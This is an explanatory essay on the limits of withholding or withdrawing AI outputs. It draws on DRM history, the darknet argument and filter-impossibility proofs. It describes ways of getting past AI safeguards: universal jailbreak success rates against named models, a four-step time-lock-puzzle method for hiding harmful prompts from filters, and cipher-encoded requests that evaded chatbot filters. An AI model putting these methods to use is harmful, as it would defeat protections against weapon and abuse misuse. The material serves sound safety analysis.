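# The limits of withdrawing or hiding AI outputs after a person has seen them

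## Where a developer can intervene, and what changes once an output is seen

Output-side controls act on what an artificial intelligence (AI) model has produced, rather than on what the model knows or who may use it. Examples include deleting a chatbot's answer after it appears on the user's screen, blocking the copy function, and taking down or tracing copies that have spread. Developers use these controls against misuse, in which a person tries to get something harmful from a model, such as a sexual image of a real person or help with a weapon.

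Film studios, record labels and game publishers have spent decades trying to stop customers from copying what they buy, and several messaging apps can delete a message from the recipient's phone after a set time. Neither approach can stop a person from using a second device to record what the first one shows or plays. How far this lesson applies to AI depends mainly on when a control acts and what the recipient wants.

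### The path of a harmful answer

When a person asks a chatbot for dangerous instructions and gets a usable reply, the process has eight stages: training data, model weights, request, generation, transmission to the user's device, display, copying and use.

The earliest control is pretraining data filtering, in which the developer removes chosen material from the training text before the model learns from it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two weaknesses of this method. Much of the material is dual-use. For example, the pathogen research that a developer might remove also enables a model to help with vaccines. A model may also still develop a dangerous capability by combining pieces of information that each looked harmless.

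What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Unlearning is further training meant to remove some of that knowledge. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests, although the knowledge may remain. Neither is secure against someone who can train the model further. According to the Frontier Model Forum, fine-tuning (additional training) on a small dataset may restore unlearned capabilities, and a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo refusal training. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, because its weights are available to download and alter. A user without access to the weights can still try a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

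At the request stage, the developer can check both the person and the wording. Access controls determine who may use which version of a model. For example, a developer might give verified medical researchers a version with fewer restrictions on questions about pathogens. Input filters reject requests based on their wording. As the model generates its answer token by token, an output classifier, a separate model, can score the text for harmfulness and stop the answer. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's models, lists three ways a request can fail, each at a different stage. An input check can return an error, the model can decline in ordinary prose, or a classifier can cut off the response while the service is sending it.

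Transmission often overlaps with generation because chatbots commonly stream their answers, showing the text piece by piece while the model is still writing. The developer's control then weakens quickly through display, copying and use. At display, the developer can delete the answer from the screen or disable the copy function. Once the output has spread, the developer can rely on watermarks, takedown requests and searches for copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts safeguards into those for developing a model, running it, and monitoring the wider world afterwards. It places the detection of AI content and the recording of its origin in the monitoring group. It also cautions that there is little evidence on how well safeguards work across the range of real-world uses.

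Once somebody acts on the answer, people other than the developer run most of the remaining defences. The Frontier Model Forum's examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA and monitoring wastewater for pathogens. Its list of responses to detected misuse is similarly divided between changing the text, by blocking or modifying a response before it reaches the user, and dealing with the person, by ending the session, sending the case to a human reviewer or calling the police.

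### Withholding and withdrawal

Withholding means stopping all or part of an output before it reaches the recipient. Withdrawal means removing or hiding an output after the recipient could see it. This definition depends on whether the recipient could see the output because the developer doesn't know whether they were looking at the screen or recording it.

Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a guide to the company's hosted version of OpenAI's models, describes a service that offers both options. By default, the service holds text in a buffer, filters it and releases it in chunks if it passes. Some customers can choose an asynchronous filter, which runs in the background while the service sends each token immediately. Warnings then arrive late, but Microsoft guarantees them within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage, or 150 to 200 words of English. The company recommends that developers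 who choose this mode build in their own remedy, such as redacting the text, so withdrawal depends on the app.

In a sample log from the same guide, a user asks for the lyrics of a Beatles song. The system sends the words one after another, and only afterward sends a notice that the filter has found protected material. The notice covers nearly 1,000 characters, all of them already delivered.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers the same choice. *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a synchronous mode, which scans each chunk before sending it, and an asynchronous mode, which sends chunks first and blocks later ones once the scan finds a problem. The asynchronous mode is faster because the user doesn't have to wait for the scan, but AWS warns that masking of sensitive information does not work in it. AWS gives no reason, but an obvious one is that a service cannot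 black out a phone number it has already sent.

A classifier that interrupts a stream falls between the two categories, because it withholds the rest of the answer but does not remove what has already been sent. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers that a refusal may come before any output or partway through, and that they should discard any partial text they have received. Anthropic still charges for the text it streamed before the refusal. If the developer has switched streaming off and set up a second model to take over refused requests, the partial text stays on the server and the second model starts afresh. The same classifier decision can therefore keep a passage from the recipient entirely or result only in a request to discard it, depending on a setting the developer controls.

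Withholding can also fail. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that a filtered request without streaming normally returns nothing, but that in rare cases part of a long response can come back. If the filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered. Any classifier will also miss some harmful text. Better detection or engineering can reduce these failures. But withdrawal falls short even when it works as designed, because the recipient receives the text before it is deleted, however quickly that happens.

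### DRM, disappearing messages and the analog hole

Digital rights management (DRM) lets a customer play or read a work while restricting copying and other uses. It is best known for its use in films, music and games, but office software has it too. Microsoft describes a version for documents and e-mail that stops an authorized reader from forwarding, copying, printing or pasting the content. The permissions are stored in the file, so the limits apply wherever the file goes.

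Disappearing messages are messages that an app deletes from the devices of both sender and recipient after an agreed time. *Disappearing messages for Signal* (moxie0, 2016) describes the feature as the encrypted messaging app Signal introduced it, with timers from five seconds to one week that start for each recipient when that person reads the message. The post calls this a "collaborative feature" for people who all want a tidy history, and says it is unsuitable where the contact is an adversary. Anyone in the chat can manage the timer, according to Signal's support page, which suggests it was not designed to restrain an unwilling recipient. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, says that nobody can guarantee a message's destruction once it is on another person's machine.

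The analog hole is the possibility of re-recording anything that a device shows or plays to a person, however the original file is protected. EFF, a digital-rights group that campaigns against attempts to close the hole by law, explains that eyes and ears are analog, so a device must turn every digital work into light or sound before anyone can enjoy it. Another device can then record that light or sound as a new file. A common example is photographing a screen with a phone, which works even if the device displaying the image has perfect encryption and blocks screenshots.

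Companies that sell document protection know that it can't stop every form of copying once a document is displayed. Microsoft says in its *RMS FAQ*, on the rights-management service behind its Office restrictions, that the encryption can withstand known cryptographic attacks by people with no right to the document, but that a user who is allowed to view it could copy it by hand or take a picture of it. A customer reported to Microsoft, as a security vulnerability, that an ordinary screen-capture program worked on a confidential e-mail. The company's Raymond Chen replied in *Windows Confidential* that sometimes there is no way to prevent a user from pointing a camera at the monitor.

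### Why text is the easiest case

Text copied from a screen loses nothing that matters, whereas a film recorded from a screen has a duller picture and worse sound, which some viewers will pay to avoid. A crooked photograph of a page still contains every word on it, and software can turn the photograph back into editable text. ADTmag's *Windows Rights Management Service not ready for prime time* (2004) describes a reviewer capturing a protected document from the screen in thirty seconds, and points out that character recognition would then yield an editable copy. Anyone with a phone can now do both steps, and a patient person can also retype the text. If the valuable part is short, such as a name, a quantity or the one step the reader was missing, the reader can just remember it, and no control on devices can prevent that.

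Much of what models write never appears on a screen. Other programs request it through an interface and receive the answer as data in memory. Programs normally store these answers. Anthropic instructs developers to continue a conversation by sending the model's earlier answer back unchanged with the next request, so the program has to store it. Clearing a chat window or disabling a copy button doesn't affect this stored text. The company can ask the program's author to delete it, but the author may not do so.

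### Four questions for any control

**Does the recipient cooperate?** In *drm talk for hp research* (2005), Cory Doctorow distinguishes two situations that are both called security. When a customer sends a credit-card number to a shop, encryption protects it from a third party who wants to intercept it. With DRM there are only two parties, because the attacker is also the intended recipient, and the sender has to give them the work in readable form. AI misuse resembles DRM when the person who typed the request is the one the developer wants to stop. Withdrawal can work well for a user who comes across disturbing content by accident, or for an employee who doesn't want to leak anything and only needs a barrier against carelessness, because their situation is the same as or close to the credit-card case.

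A claim that a control works should therefore specify the opponent, because the same control can do well against one and badly against another. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the time of use, a wider set than output-side controls, and found the underlying technology of fifteen in commercial production. But this readiness applies only when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

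In *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, Doctorow argues against the idea that copy protection need only stop average people. The average person doesn't have to break anything, because they can search for a copy that someone more skilled has already extracted. This is the core of what specialists call the darknet argument. One copy of a film can therefore supply everyone. In a worse case, the copy never spreads, but a single reader with the means and the intention to act is enough to cause the harm.

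Delaying access is worthwhile if the content loses value with time, as with a film in its first weeks on sale or an unannounced company result. Some dangerous outputs also lose value. Code that exploits a software flaw is less useful after most users have installed the fix. But a method based on chemistry or biology stays valid, so a control that holds for an hour or a month delays its use by about that long.

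Some content causes harm because people can find and view it, while other content causes harm through what a reader does after closing the page. Removal reduces the first kind of harm even when copies survive, because other people don't see a copy that someone keeps privately.

Three cases give very different answers.

| | Leaked film | Intimate fake image of a real person | Instructions for a weapon |
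|---|---|---|---|
| Does the recipient cooperate? | Many customers do; the leaker does not | The maker does not; websites and many viewers may | The person who matters does not |
| Is one copy enough? | To supply everyone, yes | To begin the harm, yes; it grows with each viewer | Yes, with a capable reader |
| Does the value fade? | Largely | Slowly, if at all | Hardly |
| Does the harm need visibility? | Mostly | Largely | No |

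Of the three, the film can tolerate the most copying, as long as copying is inconvenient enough, for long enough, that most customers buy. A studio loses money when someone who would have paid doesn't, but it loses little when people who would never have paid have copies.

Withdrawing the fake image comes too late to prevent the initial harm, but may still be worth a great deal. Although the maker keeps the file, each new viewer adds to the victim's suffering, and the websites and search engines that bring those viewers have no particular reason to resist a removal request. The harm does not depend entirely on the image being visible, because someone with a hidden copy can use it for blackmail or upload it again.

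Weapon instructions are the hardest case for withdrawal because the recipient asked for the text on purpose, needs to see it only once, can use it years later and doesn't need anyone else to see it. Deleting the answer a few seconds after it appears might keep a slow or unprepared reader from seeing the last lines, but it doesn't stop a reader who had a camera running or sent the request from a program. The developer does learn of the request, because the alarm that triggered the deletion also identifies the account, which the developer can then close or report.

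## Theory of why one copy can defeat a control on copying

The darknet argument comes from *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, which Biddle, England and two colleagues wrote in 2002 at Microsoft, a company that had until then favoured DRM. They used "darknet" to mean any way of sharing digital works, including file-sharing programs, copied discs and passwords sent by e-mail. Today the word usually refers to hidden websites.

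### The darknet argument

The argument assumes that some users will get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy, that users will copy a work if they can and it interests them, and that users have fast connections to one another.

The argument depends most on the first assumption, which holds if even one expert defeats the protection or an insider takes the film before the studio encrypts it. Under the other two assumptions, that copy reaches other people, who copy it in turn. These recipients never encounter the protection because the file they receive has none. Stronger protection can delay the first copy, which may be worth paying for, but it has no effect on later copies.

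A copying network needs a way to add new works, a way to carry them to users, devices that play them, a search mechanism and storage. Opponents can attack any of these. DRM tries to keep unprotected works from entering the network. Proposals to make every player check for watermarks would target the playing devices, but Biddle and colleagues considered them technically flawed. Legal action had worked best against search mechanisms. Napster, the service that made file sharing popular, left the music on its users' computers but kept a central index, and lawsuits over that index effectively closed the service.

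Biddle and colleagues expected that without a global index, people would go back to sharing among friends, which is much harder to observe or prosecute. Popular works would still spread, because each person belongs to several circles of friends and even a small circle is likely to include someone who has a top-20 song.

The same reasoning applies to tools that break the protection. A DRM system is weak to "break once, break everywhere" if a method that defeats one customer's player also works on everyone else's, and strong if breaking one player doesn't help an attacker break another. The paper's example of a weak system is DVD encryption. Code for removing it spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, although US law in principle made it a crime to develop such code. For a studio, such code is worse than a leaked film because it opens every disc with that encryption.

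Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, restated the argument in *DarkNet*, a November 2002 blog post for Princeton CITP. He wrote that where file sharing is widespread, copy prevention must be perfect, because one uncontained copy can supply everyone who wants one. He called this "break once, infringe anywhere" and saw little hope of perfect prevention. He added that independent security experts had agreed on these points for years, and that the paper drew attention partly because its authors worked for Microsoft.

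### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose that n people receive a work and that each leaks it with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that one particular person doesn't leak it is 1 − p, and the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one customer in 1,000 leaks and there are 10,000 customers, then p = 0.001 and n = 10,000. The chance that nobody leaks is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.000045, so the chance of at least one leak is about 99.995%. Protection ten times better, with one leaker in 10,000, only lowers this to 63%. To get it below 1%, the studio would need p to be about one in a million.

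The formula assumes that customers succeed or fail independently, which is a simplification. If they all have the same software lock, their chances of breaking it rise and fall together. Nobody can copy the work until someone finds a flaw, after which almost anyone can. The formula may then overstate the chance of a first leak, and it does not estimate how many will follow.

A person who asks a chatbot for weapon instructions is the only recipient, so n = 1 and the formula reduces to p. But p is now close to 1, because this person wants the text and can prepare to record it. If they have a 95% chance of keeping a copy, the chance of a leak is also 95%, however many other people use the chatbot.

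Since one reader is enough, no sharing network is needed either, and the legal measures that worked against Napster have no network to target. Withdrawal can lower p only if it removes the text before the person has recorded or understood it.

Withholding lowers the chance q that a harmful answer reaches the person. For one request, the chance that the person ends up with a copy is q × p. But the person can ask again, so the leak formula applies with attempts in place of recipients. After k independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − qp)^k. If a filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000 and the person always saves what arrives, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is again 99.995%.

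Real attempts are not independent, because small variations on a request tend to fail together, and a provider that notices the failures can close the account. A limit on attempts therefore helps a great deal when a system withholds outputs, but much less when it withdraws them after someone has seen them, because a prepared recipient may need only one attempt to make a copy.

### How far the argument carries over to AI

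Biddle and colleagues limited their claims to works distributed to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people. They excluded military, industrial and personal secrets, which typically have few recipients. A chatbot's answer to one user is not a mass-market work, so the paper does not strictly cover it. The case against withdrawing weapon instructions rests on what the recipient wants and does not depend on file sharing.

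The exclusion of secrets is still useful for thinking about AI. Someone protecting a secret usually shares it with few people (a small n) and picks recipients who are unlikely to pass it on (a low p), for example by vetting them. A chatbot open to the public does neither. A developer that gives a capability only to verified researchers is closer to someone sharing a secret.

Even for films and music, whether one copy can defeat DRM depends on how quickly and widely copies spread. Biddle and colleagues reasoned that even sophisticated DRM would be ineffective if works could reach every interested user instantly, while even DRM weak to "break once, break everywhere" would be highly effective if users lived in isolated small groups. Most real networks lie between these extremes, and Biddle and colleagues called for measurements of how fast works spread through them.

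A film is also one fixed object, whereas a model writes a new answer each time. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains that a model uses a random number, called the seed, to vary its responses, so the same question can produce different text. A saved answer may help someone else with the same question, but it won't help them with the next step or explain why their first attempt failed. A leaked answer therefore resembles a leaked film only if many people want the same information and the answer is complete.

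The closer match is between a reusable DRM break and a reusable jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) uses the term "universal jailbreak" for a strategy that consistently gets past a model's safeguards on most target questions in a domain, such as chemical weapons. Like the DVD code, such a jailbreak gives access to a whole class of material, including answers nobody has requested yet.

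In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of the domains they tested, which covered cyberattacks and several kinds of weapon. They collected 67 basic techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and in July 2026 tried 1,000 random combinations of them on each of four models. Of the 1,000 combinations, 63 were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. When experts chose the combinations, 385 out of 500 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. Neither method found any against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

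A universal jailbreak for a hosted model comes close to "break once, break everywhere", because all users' requests go to the same model behind the same filters. Biddle and colleagues made a similar point about pay television, where an operator's exposure to piracy grows with the number of customers who share a decryption key. Jailbreaks don't always transfer between companies' models, and a combination that defeats Grok may fail against Claude. But Timm and colleagues point out that a person refused by one model can try others. That person's access depends more on the least secure model able to do the job than on the most secure one.

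DRM and hosted models differ in how easily they can be repaired. A studio could not re-encrypt the DVDs already in people's homes. Some DRM vendors built systems they could update after sale, but the provider of a hosted model can make repairs more easily because every request passes through its servers. It can add a filter for all users at once without retraining the model. Timm and colleagues expected such fixes to make jailbreaks copied word for word from public sources less effective, so they wrote new prompts that used the same mechanisms. A patch may therefore stop a particular prompt but not a variation of it.

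A provider also has to find out about a jailbreak before patching it. Publishing a jailbreak lets more people use it but may alert the provider, so someone planning serious harm has a reason to keep a good one private. Patching can't retrieve answers the jailbreak has already produced, and the provider can't patch copies of an open-weight model that people run on their own machines.

### A proof about filters outside the model

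To withhold or withdraw an answer automatically, a system must recognize that the answer or the request is harmful. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) asked whether a filter separate from the model can do this reliably. The team includes Shafi Goldwasser, who won a Turing Award for her work in cryptography.

Their main result concerns filters that read the user's prompt and either reject it or pass it to the model. Developers can train such a filter by sending the model test prompts, but the filter cannot access the model's weights when in use. It also runs much faster than the model, which is realistic because a filter as large as the model would add cost and delay. The filter must accept nearly all innocent prompts, because otherwise it could reject everything. The innocent prompts must also be varied enough to hide something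 in.

The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Anyone can solve such a puzzle after a set amount of computation but, as far as cryptographers know, not much sooner, even with many computers working in parallel. In the standard version, the maker multiplies two secret primes, p and q, to get N and chooses a starting number r. The solution is r^(2^t) mod N, found by squaring r repeatedly, t times in all, and taking the remainder on division by N each time. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one after another. The maker can get the solution faster by first reducing the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1).

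A small example shows the shortcut. Take the primes 7 and 11, so that N = 77, and let r = 2 and t = 10. The solver squares r ten times modulo N, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and so on until the tenth result, 16. The maker divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, keeps the remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16 directly. With very large primes and a large t, the maker still finishes quickly, while the solver must work for as long as the maker chose.

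An attacker can use such a puzzle to smuggle a request past the filter in four steps:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. With some further processing, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits.
2. A program that writes ordinary prompts needs random bits to choose its words. The attacker supplies these bits instead, and gets an innocent-looking prompt, such as a request for a poem, whose exact wording encodes the puzzle.
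3. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't reliably distinguish this prompt from an honest one.
4. The model works backward from the wording to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts for which this attack works against every filter that is much faster than the model. They designed the model in the proof to look for hidden puzzles. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) state explicitly in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Ball's co-author Greg Gluch, that the theorem does not show that any given deployed model can be jailbroken.

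Ball and colleagues concede that their model behaves in a contrived way, but reply that flaws that looked artificial in theory have led to real attacks, as in 2016, when thieves used one to steal over $60 million through contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. There is also some direct evidence that the gap in computing power between filters and models matters. Quanta Magazine describes researchers who wrote forbidden requests in a simple substitution cipher. The filters on several commercial chatbots couldn't decode the requests, but the models could, and answered them.

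The version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* published in 2026, by Ball, Gluch and colleagues, proves a different result for output filters. For any model, there is another model and a measure of harm for which no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's ordinary ones. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. But neither the filter nor the model can consult the measure of harm, which may take far more computation than either can perform. The paper gives the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The harm might emerge only when a company carries out the plan.

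They also acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognize. Plainly worded weapon instructions are closer to this easy case than the business plan is, although a filter may still confuse them with legitimate research. The theorem is more relevant if the user gets the model to disguise its answer and then decodes it.

The theorem on prompts doesn't cover two kinds of filter. The first is about as powerful as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that such a filter might still be fooled, and that its developers would have to make it trustworthy too. The second reads the model's internals. Cunningham and colleagues built one at Anthropic that uses activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it generates an answer. The theorem doesn't settle whether this kind of filter works.

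Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. That is reasonable for the worst case, but an honestly trained model may need much less investment in safety. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer withdrawal to withholding, because a developer will neither withhold nor delete a harmful answer that no filter flags.

### What proofs leave to measurement

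A perfect filter blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite text, such a filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the rules forbid it. A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a ban on computer programs that would ever perform a harmful action does not, because no algorithm can predict this for every program. Any filter for a rule like that makes infinitely many mistakes, however much computing power it has.

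This result is less limiting in practice than it sounds. Real models have a maximum output length, so the number of possible outputs is finite and a perfect filter exists in principle, although the proof doesn't show how to build it. A filter could also make infinitely many mistakes, but only on texts that almost never come up. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for a filter's average error.

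A filter with a low average error rate can still allow large losses if an attacker chooses the requests. If attackers account for a share α of all uses, obtain a forbidden output with probability σ, and cause a loss of at least λ when they do, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. As a hypothetical example, if one use in a million came from an attacker who succeeded half the time and caused $1 billion of damage with each success, the expected loss would be at least $500 per use, even if the filter almost never made a mistake with anyone else.

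No theorem determines these three numbers. Limits on access can reduce α, and testers can estimate σ by attacking the system. Theory also can't determine how many ordinary users would save a text before it disappears, which matters for controls aimed at careless or accidental recipients.

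## The historical record of copy protection for films, music and games

Companies have tried copy protection on paying customers for decades, and their experience provides some of the numbers that theory does not. The idea is older than electronics. The violinist Niccolò Paganini worried that people would copy his concertos, so he gave the orchestra its scores just before a rehearsal or performance and collected them afterwards. Many of the works were lost as a result, according to Anderson's *Copyright and DRM* (2020), a chapter on the history and engineering of copy protection. Copying a score by hand is slow, so a musician who had the pages for one evening could keep little of them, whereas later recipients had recording machines.

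### Video cassettes and satellite television

Film studios were so afraid of home video recorders that they at first refused to release films on cassette. Some later used Macrovision, a system that added false timing pulses to the recording. A television could still show the film, but the pulses disrupted a home recorder's circuits and spoiled the copy. Anderson describes the system as easy to defeat. The studios still prospered, and by 2000 recorded cassettes brought in most of the income of companies such as Disney, partly because rental shops had given people a reason to buy a recorder and later made them want to own films.

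Macrovision depended on the design of the recorder, because a machine that ignored the pulses would make a clean copy. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which also bans tools for breaking DRM, therefore required manufacturers to build new home video recorders that the pulses would disrupt. It exempted anything a camcorder recorded through its lens.

Satellite television operators had an advantage over the studios because they sold a continuing service. Each subscriber had a smartcard that supplied the set-top box with keys for the channels they had paid for. In the mid-1990s, pirates were cloning each new card within months. Replacing the cards cost several dollars per subscriber, when most subscriptions were under $20 a month, so operators didn't want to do it more than once a year. By mid-1995, Britain's Sky TV was losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards.

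The operators found cheaper responses. They disabled clones without issuing new cards by broadcasting instructions that only genuine cards handled correctly. They also moved to chips that only a handful of laboratories could reverse-engineer, and they sued the main sellers or had them jailed. These measures were effective because a cloned card was useful only while it worked with the operator's signal. Operators could do nothing about programmes that people had already taped, such as football matches.

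### DVD encryption

When electronics companies introduced the DVD in 1996, the studios refused to release their best films on it without copy protection. Engineers added an encryption system, CSS, at the last minute. US export rules limited its key to 40 bits, or about a trillion possible keys, and poor design reduced the effective length to 16 bits, or 65,536 possible keys. Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, worked out the algorithm and wrote DeCSS, the decryption program that later appeared on T-shirts. The industry's lawyers obtained injunctions against people who posted it. Many others saw the injunctions as censorship and spread the program further. Norway prosecuted Johansen, and an appeal court acquitted him in 2003.

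Some of the people who wanted to break CSS, the encryption on DVDs, had paid for their discs. The consortium behind the DVD required software makers to hide how their players worked, which was incompatible with the Linux operating system, whose code is public. To watch their discs, Linux users with DVD drives had to either break the encryption or switch to Windows. A control that obstructs legitimate use can give skilled people a reason to attack it.

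Manufacturers were also half-hearted about enforcing the studios' rules. DVDs carried region codes meant to stop a disc sold in one part of the world from playing in another, but customers preferred players that could ignore them. According to Anderson, every manufacturer therefore wanted to sell the second most insecure player on the market, which would attract buyers while Hollywood's lawyers pursued whoever was selling the most insecure one.

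Although CSS failed, DVDs sold very well, and by 2008 Disney was making most of its money from them. In 2001 a film of about four gigabytes still took hours to send over a home internet connection, so file size slowed copying even after the encryption no longer did. A page of text is roughly a million times smaller than a DVD, so it lacks this protection.

### The music industry's watermarks

Record companies had a harder problem than the studios because they had been selling unencrypted CDs since the 1980s. In 1998 they joined with electronics and software companies to form the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI). Its plan relied on watermarks, signals that devices can detect but listeners can't hear. New players and recorders would check for the mark and reject music copied without permission.

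In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) invited the public to attack its candidate technologies, four of which were watermarks. It gave participants about three weeks and offered up to $10,000. Edward Felten and colleagues at Princeton, Rice University and Xerox reported that they had defeated all four watermarks, although SDMI disputed this. The researchers gave up any claim to the prize so that they could publish their methods.

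The following April, as the team prepared to present its paper, the record industry's trade association warned that publishing it could expose the researchers to legal action under the DMCA. The team withdrew the paper, went to court for the right to publish it, and presented it in August 2001. By then SDMI had suspended its work without agreeing on a system.

The DVD consortium tried something similar for video, with the analog hole in mind. Its scheme marked each work as free to copy, "copy once only" or "never copy". The mark was supposed to survive conversion to an analog signal, and a compliant recorder that copied a "copy once only" programme would change its mark to "never copy". Families could then tape a television programme to watch later, but couldn't copy the recording. A version of the scheme ended up in Blu-ray, which Anderson counts as a commercial failure.

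### Attempts to close the analog hole by law

A watermark can stop a recording only if the manufacturer builds the recorder to detect the mark and block the recording, and manufacturers had little reason to do this voluntarily. If even one company sold a recorder without a detector, people who wanted to copy films could buy that one, just as they had looked for DVD players that ignored region codes. The film industry therefore asked Congress to require detectors.

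In March 2002 Senator Ernest Hollings introduced a bill to ban the sale of digital media devices without government-approved copy protection. The next month the Motion Picture Association of America, which represents the large studios, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that closing the "analog hole" (the ability to copy protected works by re-recording their analog output) would require watermark detectors in all devices that convert analog signals to digital ones. The bill never came to a vote.

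Converters of this kind are basic components of phones, hearing aids, cars and medical scanners as well as video equipment. A complete rule would have had to cover all of them, along with imports, home-made devices and the huge number of recorders already in use. It would also have caused trouble for people who weren't copying anything. Anderson gives the example of a player that wrongly detects a "never copy" mark in a parent's video of a child's birthday party, so the parent needs a pirate player to watch it.

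In December 2005, Representatives James Sensenbrenner and John Conyers introduced a narrower bill, the Digital Transition Content Security Act. It would have required devices that digitize analog video signals to detect and obey two copy-control marks. The bill targeted the signal sent from one machine to another, so it would not have prevented someone from filming a television screen with a camera. It never came to a vote either.

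In April 2005, Congress made it a federal crime to record a film in a cinema. The law regulates what people do rather than what their machines can do, and it is enforceable because cinema staff can watch the audience, which nobody does in a private home.

### Filming the screen

In May 2009 the film industry itself recommended using the analog hole. At US Copyright Office hearings on exceptions to the DMCA's ban on breaking encryption, teachers asked for permission to extract short clips from DVDs for their classes. The MPAA objected that they could film the screen instead, and showed a video of someone filming a television with a camcorder. In 2010 the government nevertheless allowed university teachers to break the encryption for short clips if they had reasonable grounds to think this was necessary.

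The disagreement was about quality. A film lecturer discussing lighting or colour may need a better picture than a camcorder can give.

Streaming services have since made it harder to copy films on the viewer's own device. A screenshot of a streamed film often shows a black rectangle instead of the picture, because the operating system and graphics hardware keep ordinary capture programs from reading the decrypted video. App makers can use similar features to protect other content, as Signal does for messages. These features block the easiest way to copy and probably stop many people who would have saved something on a whim, but they can't prevent someone from recording the screen with a camera on another device.

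Pirated video remains widespread despite these measures. *Binge, Bot, Repeat* (2026), a study of piracy on the messaging app Telegram, estimated potential lost revenue of $8.17 billion for content from the United States and $3.72 billion for content from Japan. The calculation assumes that 1% of a post's views come from people who watched the film or programme, and that each of these viewers represents a potential loss of revenue. Both assumptions are guesses, so the totals are only a rough indication of scale.

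Remote deletion has worked better where the seller controls the device and the customer isn't expecting it. Amazon once removed copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles because of a dispute over the edition. The customers had no warning and no reason to have made copies.

### What a crack costs a game publisher

The best evidence on what DRM is worth comes from Denuvo, software that publishers such as EA, Ubisoft and Capcom add to PC games to prevent tampering with their DRM. Crackers, the people who remove such protection, have broken some Denuvo games within days and others only after a year or more, which makes it possible to compare the sales of games cracked early and late.

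William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina studied 86 games protected by Denuvo and released on Steam, an online store for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Publishers rarely disclose sales figures, so he used Steam user reviews and player counts as proxies, as Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* explains. According to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024), he found that a game cracked in its first week earned about 20% less in total than it would have with Denuvo intact. The loss was 5% for a crack six weeks after release and nearly zero after twelve weeks.

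A simple comparison of cracked and uncracked games could mislead if crackers chose their targets by popularity. Volckmann looked for characteristics that predicted an early crack and, according to heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long*, found that neither price nor user ratings did. TechSpot reports that he therefore treated the timing of cracks as random, which makes it possible to use the games cracked later to estimate roughly what those cracked early would otherwise have earned.

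The design is reasonable but has weaknesses. Reviews and player counts track sales imperfectly, and crackers may respond to something missing from the data, such as how much pirates are talking about a game. The publishers of all 86 games had also decided that Denuvo was worth paying for, so these games may be unusually exposed to piracy. Summaries of the average loss also differ, from about 15% of revenue in TechSpot and heise online to 19% in Slashdot. The weekly estimates are more useful than either average because they show when the protection matters.

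Mein-MMO's *"20 Percent"*, a German gaming site's account of the study, reports that in those years Denuvo protected three-quarters of the games for about seven weeks and half for five months. Some of the site's figures don't match the other accounts, so these are approximate. If they are roughly right, Denuvo protected at least half of the games for as long as the protection had any measurable value.

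Volckmann saw little justification for keeping Denuvo for more than three months. The software can cause technical problems and many players dislike it, so removing it might even attract buyers. Several large publishers, including Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix, already use Denuvo at launch and remove it months later, according to TechSpot.

### What happened when record labels dropped DRM

Laurina Zhang, then at Western University in Canada, studied the opposite change, in which the seller removed the protection. EMI, one of the four major record companies, dropped DRM from its whole catalogue in April 2007. The other three did not finish doing so until April 2009. For those two years, shoppers could buy EMI's downloads without DRM, while most of its competitors' downloads still had it.

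Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, used monthly US sales of 5,864 albums by 634 artists to compare the change in EMI's online sales after April 2007 with the change for similar albums from the other companies. This comparison controls for fixed differences between albums and for anything that affected all the companies equally, such as the growth of online shopping. She estimated that removing DRM raised digital sales by 10%.

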